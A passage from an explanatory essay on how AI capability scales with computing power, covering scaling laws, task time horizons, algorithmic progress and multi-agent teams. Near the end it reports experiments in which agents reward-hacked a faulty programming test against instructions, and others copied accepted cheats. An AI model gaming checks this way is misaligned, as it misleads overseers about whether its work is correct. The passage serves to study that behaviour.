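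**Mathematics.** Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024) gave a more careful version of Myhrvold's view. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from the usual axioms. Dean and Naibo argued that open questions would therefore stay difficult for computers to settle, for essentially the same reason they are difficult for people. Their examples included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They found that three successes by computers each relied on brute-force search and settled only a simple kind of statement, one that a single finite object is enough to establish.

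In June 2026 Fortnow also saw a "huge chasm" between the problems AI had solved and the Millennium Prize problems, a list of seven questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) adds that for each success there were hundreds of problems on which AI had made no visible progress. Five months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The hypothesis is about infinitely many numbers, so checking a finite list of cases could not have proved it, and it does not fit the pattern that Dean and Naibo described.

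The theorem they started from still holds, because it is about a method that works for *every* statement. Mathematicians care about a tiny selection of statements, which tend to be connected to things they already understand. A long proof also consists of smaller results, and Lean can confirm each one separately. That makes the search more like opening Simon's faulty safe, where each dial clicks at the right setting, than like guessing the whole combination at once. Blind search would be hopeless at this length, since even a 100-character proof using an alphabet of 50 is one of about 10^170 possible strings.

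Successes like these can't show that AI will solve any particular unsolved problem. Fortnow still does not expect any human or machine to settle P versus NP in his lifetime, because nobody knows how to reason about all possible fast algorithms at once.

### Codes and chaos

The usual ways around a hard problem work badly against a good code. Its designers choose the key at random, so typical cases are as hard as they can make them. A nearly correct key reveals nothing, so an attacker can't tell when part of a guess is right. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, a common type, and each extra bit would double the time.

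This protection rests on unproven beliefs. Even P ≠ NP would not guarantee it, because a code needs problems that are hard nearly every time, and a clever method might break a particular code without trying all the keys. Fortnow nevertheless singles out code-breaking as something a fast method for all NP problems would add to what computers can already do. Branwen points out that an attacker can also get around the mathematical problem. Intelligence agencies have stolen keys, tampered with computers in the post and exploited faulty software. An AI that could not break a code might still persuade an employee to reveal the password.

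Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, making every measurement a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, however fast the computer. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest.

Branwen answers with a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on a fingertip will fall, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and making small corrections. The weather is much harder to control because it would have to be measured closely and acted on in many places at once. More computing power would not provide the instruments or the means of acting.

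## Are the returns to more computing power linear, diminishing or exponential?

Developers have to measure how much an AI improves when they spend ten times as much on computing, because nobody can work it out from a worst-case theorem. They usually begin by measuring how well a language model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of its training.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". You do the same for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0, and a model that gives every correct token a probability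 of 40 per cent has a loss of 0.92.

### How slowly loss falls

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models over a wide range of sizes. They found that if the model and its training text grow in the right proportions, the loss L falls as a small power of C, the number of operations in the training run:

L = a / C^0.05,

where a is a constant. Doubling C lowers the loss by about 3 per cent. Larger cuts quickly become expensive:

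| Cut in loss | Computing power needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times as much |
| 10% | 8 times |
| 20% | 87 times |
| 50% | about 1 million times |

The work needed to reach a given loss therefore grows as (1/L)^20, which is polynomial but far steeper than n⁵.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used the same amount of computing. They also fitted a formula in which the loss can never fall below about 1.69, however much computing is used, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. In their formula, halving the part of the loss above this floor takes about 90 times the computing power. That would bring a model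 with a loss of 1.99 down to 1.84, which removes half of the avoidable error and 7.5 per cent of the total. Halving the total would be impossible, because it would take the loss below the floor.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that these are very poor returns. He called it a paradox because AI was improving quickly anyway, partly because developers kept increasing the input. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train a notable model has multiplied by about 4.3 every year since 2010. At that pace, under the 2020 formula, the loss falls by 7 per cent every year and halves in nine and a half years. Returns to computing diminish, but as with research on chips, progress over time looks steady as long as someone pays for exponential growth in the input.

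### What a small cut in loss is worth

The other part of the explanation may be that a small cut in loss is worth a lot. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of losses and argued that tracking them is key to understanding progress in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the models typically give the correct next token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

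That improvement is modest for a single token, but it compounds over a passage. If both models perform at their average on a passage of 100 tokens, the one with a loss of 0.76 gives the whole passage a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests how a small cut in a network's average loss might bring a new ability. A network learns superficial patterns first, because they are the easiest to represent. It can memorise some sums, but memorising every sum on the internet would take far more room than learning to add. With enough text and a large enough network, the best way to predict the answers is to do the arithmetic. Few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning it hardly lowers the average loss, but a user will notice the difference. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up a new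 task from a few examples in the user's prompt. Branwen thought the standard test scores would not have led anyone to expect its range of abilities.

But nobody can predict which ability will appear at which loss, and usefulness can rise while the loss barely moves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes the company's progress in that period almost entirely to later stages of training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The model that produced the mathematical results probably benefited from these improvements as well as from a lower loss, so its success is weak evidence of how much the lower loss helped by itself.

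### One record on two scales

Chess ratings show how much the description of progress can depend on the scale. In the model behind them, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with some constants added. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength.

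Suppose a chess program's rating rises by 100 points a year. The rating grows linearly, but the program's strength multiplies by about 1.8 every year, so after ten years it is rated 1,000 points higher and is 316 times as strong. Ord notes that some papers have described progress in chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally have described it as exponential.

Test scores can also distort the picture because they have a maximum, and gains look small as scores approach it. Understanding AI gives the scores of successive OpenAI models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9, GPT-4 86.4 and GPT-4.1 90.2. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Although GPT-4.1 gained only 3.8 points over GPT-4, it closed about half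 of the remaining gap to that ceiling.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, concludes that nobody can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", because no measure of capability has equal units. An extra point on a benchmark, unlike an extra degree Celsius, does not represent the same increase everywhere on the scale. This seems right for capability in general, but it matters less for a particular use. For example, a company can measure how many insurance claims an AI processes per dollar, and that measure does have equal units.

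### Longer tasks from more reliable steps

The length of task an AI can finish is a popular measure because people find it easy to interpret, but it can make tiny gains in reliability look very large. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability pⁿ, which equals one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success per step | Failures | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished 80% of the time |
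|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | about 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by giving models a table of numbers and telling them which ones to add to a running total, so that success depended only on carrying out the steps. Larger models kept the total right for many more steps, even when smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single step.

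This does not turn diminishing returns to computing power into exponential ones. For reliable systems, the length of task they can complete is inversely proportional to their failure rate per step, so doubling the length requires halving the failure rate. If the failure rate fell as slowly as loss does in the 2020 formula, doubling the length would still take a million times the computing power. It may fall much faster, since much of the loss comes from details that don't matter to a task, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, but how fast it falls has to be measured separately.

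The formula also assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes, so they became less reliable as the task went on. But an agent that tests its work and fixes its errors can finish much longer tasks than the formula predicts.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on real tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates the horizon by running each model on more than a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve in which the odds of success fall as the tasks get longer.

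*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes, and episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about six times in 32 months. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. For models released since 2024, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

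GPT-5's success rate appears to fall more slowly as tasks get longer than the independent-errors formula predicts. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, as the formula assumes, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so the ratio was 5.5. On a nine-hour task, a curve of the type METR uses, fitted to those two points, gives GPT-5 a 24% chance of success, compared with 6% under a constant risk. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so some long ones consist mostly of easy work.

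Equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that nearly all tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. They also note that METR had no valid measurements of the human time for 29 per cent of the tasks and had to use an expert's estimate instead.

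By mid-2026 the test's tasks were also becoming too short to measure the best models. The longest took people 16 hours, and Ord reports that METR warned against using the test to estimate longer horizons. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a set that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

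An AI with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Ord compares the measure to an engineer's mean time between failures, which is infinite for a machine that never fails, though its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. Similarly, an infinite horizon would mean only that the AI does tasks of the kind METR tests without mistakes.

### More chips or better methods?

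So far, "more computing power" has meant more operations with the same methods. Better methods let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, so they shift the whole curve relating operations to results.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better software has the same effect as increasing computing power about sixfold each year. They combined many benchmarks into one scale of ability and estimated how much of the rise came from software and how much from extra training computation. Epoch AI, the research group behind the work, says frontier models gain about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the sixfold gain came on top of 4.3-fold annual growth in computation, developers would have the equivalent of 26 times as much computing power each year. Under the 2020 formula, the loss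 would then halve in a little over four years instead of nine and a half.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the training run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, retrained models with public methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of what the largest current models are thought to need.

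Many improvements help much only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Most of the benefit depends on having the bigger computer, so there is no clean way to divide the credit between the computer and the design.

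Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Anthropic has confirmed that this includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). For comparison, Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which methods work, so a company with few chips would probably also be slower to improve its methods.

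OpenAI's pretraining losses are consistent with this view. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. Starting from a loss of 0.9, a drop of 0.156 would take about 45 times the computing power by the 2020 formula. OpenAI is unlikely to have expanded its training runs that much within a year, so better data and methods probably accounted for most of the drop. The calculation is rough because OpenAI measures loss on its own code, for which the exponent may be different.

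### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also use more computing power after training, by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success and a program can recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which reaches 90 per cent after 45 attempts, 99 per cent after 90 and 99.9 per cent after 135. The success rate shows sharply diminishing returns, although every 45 extra attempts cut the failure rate to a tenth of its previous value. If answers are hard to check, extra attempts help much less, because someone has to pick the right one.

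In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI in a lower-compute setting, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Each doubling of computing power added about 1.6 percentage points on average.

Training costs are spread over everyone who uses a model, but the cost of long reasoning recurs with every task. Ord has warned that running some models costs nearly as much per hour of work as hiring a person. If longer time horizons came mainly from spending more on each task, they would not be much use to a business. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects that explanation for most recent gains. A reader's comment on it proposes checking whether the cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. If an AI goes from one-hour tasks costing $5 to eight-hour tasks costing $40,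 an hour's work still costs $5, but if the longer tasks cost $400, it costs $50.

High costs may also be temporary. If the price of a given level of ability falls by 90 per cent a year, a task that costs a hundred times too much today becomes affordable in two years.

### Slowing, steady or accelerating?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports that three of the four measures it tested had sped up. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. The best fit used one straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. The table combines these results with the other records.

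| Measure | Recent trend | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam scores | slowing, until developers stopped reporting them | scores are close to the maximum |
| WeirdML V2, programming with five attempts and no outside tools | steady | only about a year of data from before reasoning models |
| Epoch's general index of benchmarks | faster since 2024 | mostly mathematics and programming |
| Epoch's mathematics index | faster since 2024 | a program can check the answers |
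| METR's time horizon | exponential, with faster doubling since 2024 | mostly software tasks with automatic scoring |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falling seven times faster since February 2026 | a small set of test data |

Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

Acceleration in a combined record can also come from different companies speeding up at different times. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each company gained once from training reasoning models on a large scale, Anthropic later than OpenAI. That would make the second acceleration weaker evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

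Researchers have tracked AI for much less time on work that a program cannot score. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Each of these tests took place at a single point in time, so they show how far AI has to go in this kind of work but not how fast it is improving.

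## Do larger teams of AI agents get more done?

A developer with computing power to spare can run one AI agent for longer or run several at once. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on one task and exchange messages or results. Researchers who compare teams with single agents get very different answers depending on the task and on whether they let the team use more computing power.

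### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same budget, on average about 4,800 tokens per attempt. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In others, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a third kind, the agents debated as equals. A hybrid had a lead agent and also let the other agents talk to one another.

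| Task | One agent succeeds | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The rise from 35 to 63 per cent in financial analysis is a relative gain of 80.8 per cent, and the fall from 57 to 17 per cent in Minecraft is a relative loss of 70 per cent.

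Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the regulatory filings and a third looks at the effect on operations, and a lead agent combines their findings. Crafting in Minecraft, however, is a chain of steps that each depend on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any agent could see both at once, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

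The fixed token budget made this worse. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, leaving about 670 tokens per turn, while the hybrid teams took 44.3 turns, leaving about 110. The number of turns grew roughly as the team size to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than tripled the turns. Extending that curve to ten agents gives 157 turns of about 30 tokens each, enough for a sentence or two.

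Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks alone, because there was less left to gain and the overhead of coordination stayed the same. In 94 per cent of the cases they checked on two software benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help. The table includes an exception: the best team gained a little on office tasks although a single agent could do 63 per cent of them. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. How capable a model must be to reach the threshold also depends on the task, so a better model may no longer need a team for today's work but may need one for the harder work its users will probably give it.

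They report that errors grew 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a central checker. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the runs. The share of tasks that failed rose far less, from 53 per cent for single agents to 63 per cent for teams of independent agents, an increase of 1.2 times.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success from the model's ability, the task and several measures of coordination. On combinations that had not been used to fit it, the formula accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, with only the model's ability, the number of software tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36 per cent. The full formula was better at identifying the best of the five structures, which it did in 87 per cent of new cases.

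Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford also held computing power constant. According to Tandemly, they compared five kinds of team with single agents on questions that require combining several facts. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that teams' apparent advantage came largely from using more computing power, with important exceptions.

These experiments can help a developer decide how to spend a fixed budget. They don't show that spending a larger budget on more agents would be wasteful, because one agent can finish only a limited amount of work before a deadline.

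### How many opinions do thirty agents have?

Another reason to use several agents is to get several opinions. Suppose 101 agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and then vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single agent.

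Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure where a team falls between these extremes. The effect's namesake, Maximilien Ringelmann, found that people pulling together each pulled less hard than they did alone. For N agents whose answers have an average correlation of ρ, the effective team size is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 30/3.9, or about 7.7, independent agents. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth 30/15.5, or about 1.9. At that correlation, a team of any size is worth at most two independent agents.

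The correlation may also fall as the team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna write it as c/N^β and distinguish three regimes, which the table shows for c = 0.5.

| How correlation changes | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant (β = 0) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Falls as 1/√N (β = 0.5) | 4.1 | 17 | 196 |
| Falls as 1/N (β = 1) | 6.9 | 67 | 6,667 |

When β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more and more slowly relative to the team. When β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

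The main experiment used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others' answers. The ceiling was about 1.2 independent agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and about 1.8 on math word problems. So 30 debating agents gave less varied evidence than two independent ones would have.

Debate caused the ceiling only on the mathematics problems, where the correlation between agents' answers rose from 0.51 to 0.78 as they debated. On one of the multiple-choice sets, the correlation was already 0.97 before the agents saw one another's answers. When agents reconsidered their own answers without seeing the others', 30 agents were worth about six.

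A low effective size isn't always a failure, because it measures how varied the answers are, and thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one. Some of the variety in the mathematics answers came only from different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna scored each answer as right or wrong, every way of running the team reached a limit.

In a placebo test, agents saw answers to unrelated questions. This produced about the same effective team size as reconsidering alone. On the mathematics problems, accuracy started at about 10 per cent. Reconsidering alone raised it by 18 percentage points, and debate raised it by 16. The agents seem to have gained from reconsidering their answers rather than from what the other agents told them.

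Mixing three families of models raised the ceilings from 1.2 to about 1.8 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics. Mixing can also make a team worse if some of the models are weaker. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in teams with a lead agent, success was on average 12.6 percentage points lower than in teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams whose agents worked as equals gained two points.

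Most of the models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A version of Qwen four times larger had lower ceilings, since better models more often agree on the right answer. Every agent also worked on the same short question, so the experiments didn't test teams that divide a job.

### Does accuracy peak and then fall?

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) added agents one at a time, from one to eight. The agents took turns in a shared discussion for three rounds, and each read everything the others had written so far. With two large open models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall. In one test on abstract algebra, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 61 per cent with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. Teams of small models did worse than a single agent at every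 team size.

Larger teams also produce longer discussions, and the length alone might confuse a model. To test this, Li and colleagues padded every discussion to the same length with filler text, and accuracy still rose and then fell. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each. The scores above correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51, so the best team got four more right than the team of eight. Kim and colleagues saw a similar peak when they tried up to nine agents. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and teams of equals built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

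The amount of reading in such a discussion grows as the square of the number of agents. In three rounds, four agents write 12 messages. Each agent reads all the earlier messages before writing a new one, which adds up to 66 messages read. Eight agents write 24 messages and read 276.

Wu and colleagues tested Brooks's law on teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications. Total token use rose with team size, while tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents and then rose. This is a weak test of the law, which is about how long a project takes, because they did not compare finishing times or quality across team sizes. Tokens per agent can fall even if the extra agents do nothing useful, because the tokens a project needs regardless of team size are divided among more agents.

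In a separate comparison, their team with a coordinator completed 86 per cent of the required functions, against 82 per cent for a single coding agent. The team used about as many tokens and took a third longer. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

None of these experiments went beyond 32 agents, except for simulations of cheating described below. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. The solution shows that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

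1. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that infinite speeds never occur and others tried to construct a case where they do.
2. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution.
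4. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on to others.
5. One group found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so even one message per pair would have taken 18 times as many messages. On average, an agent wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, so most of the effort went into working on the problem rather than communicating.

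OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million, and the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger unreleased model and has not published that model's real cost.

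The result shows that a team this large can work on one problem without stalling, but we can't tell how much the size helped because OpenAI did not report running 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem. If 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century. A smaller team might have needed much less total time, or might never have found the solution.

### Agent teams that write software

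Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000, or 20 cents a line. The compiler could build Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code. According to course slides from UT Austin, the project took two weeks, and the programs the compiler produced ran more slowly than those from the standard compiler, GCC, even with GCC's optimisations turned off.

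The agents had no manager. Each claimed a job by leaving a file in a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. When the agents turned to compiling Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files in each run, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. The agents then ran into different bugs and could work in parallel again.

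Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has run much larger teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents working on a single project for weeks and writing over a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported on one such project, a web browser. Cursor first let all the agents coordinate as equals through a shared file, which an agent had to lock while it claimed a task. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Amdahl's formula gives this result when more than a third of the work has to wait in a single queue.

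Cursor then organized the agents into a hierarchy. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can appoint sub-planners for parts of it. Each worker carries out a task without talking to the others. At the end of every cycle, a judge decides whether the project is finished (Willison, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026).

This structure avoids the queue but uses many tokens. Cursor's agents used trillions of tokens to write somewhat over a million lines, which is on the order of a million tokens per line. Carlini's used about 2.1 billion for 100,000 lines, or 21,000 per line. The companies may count tokens differently, and a browser may be harder to write than a compiler, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much of the difference is due to team size.

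### Why the large teams did not seize up

The work in the large projects could be divided, and their organisers put a lot of effort into dividing it. In a search for a proof, thousands of attempts can fail harmlessly as long as one succeeds, but in Minecraft a wrong step by one agent spoils the work of all the others. In the experiments with debating agents, every agent answered the same question, so the work was not divided.

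They could also check results automatically, using Lean for proofs and tests for a compiler. Such checks let a team keep one good answer out of thousands. The debating agents had nothing to check their answers against, so they had to vote, and an answer that only one agent found would lose.

Finally, the agents mostly shared finished work instead of holding conversations. *How a Crowd of Anonymous AI Agents Broke a 40-Year Math Record* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website built around this idea. The site lists 15 open problems in mathematics, each with a program that scores proposed solutions. Agents can leave notes in a forum, and anyone can download the best solution so far and start from it without reading all the attempts that led to it. The OS/360 programmers, by contrast, each received every document.

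Much of the world's work lacks one or more of these features. No program can check whether a company's strategy is good, and a lawyer's argument in court has to be coherent as a whole. The successes with mathematics and code are strong evidence about tasks of that kind, but teams that plan a product launch may be more like the teams that argued about multiple-choice questions.

### How cheating spreads

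A shared record also spreads bad ideas. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid's agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

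When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that listed its teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated, although nearly all the cheats were labelled as rejected in the record. One likely reason is that every correct solution failed the faulty test, and agents could learn from the record how to pass it. If so, deleting a rejected cheat from the record should work better than labelling it.

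Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent instead of 30.

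The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But in one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, after reading that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

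How much a large team can rely on automatic checking therefore depends on how hard the check is to fool. Ten thousand agents will try many more ways to pass a faulty test than one agent would, and once one of them finds a way, the others can copy it. Lean is much harder to fool than an ordinary set of tests, but someone still has to make sure that the statement it checks is the one people wanted proved.

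### Copies and colleagues

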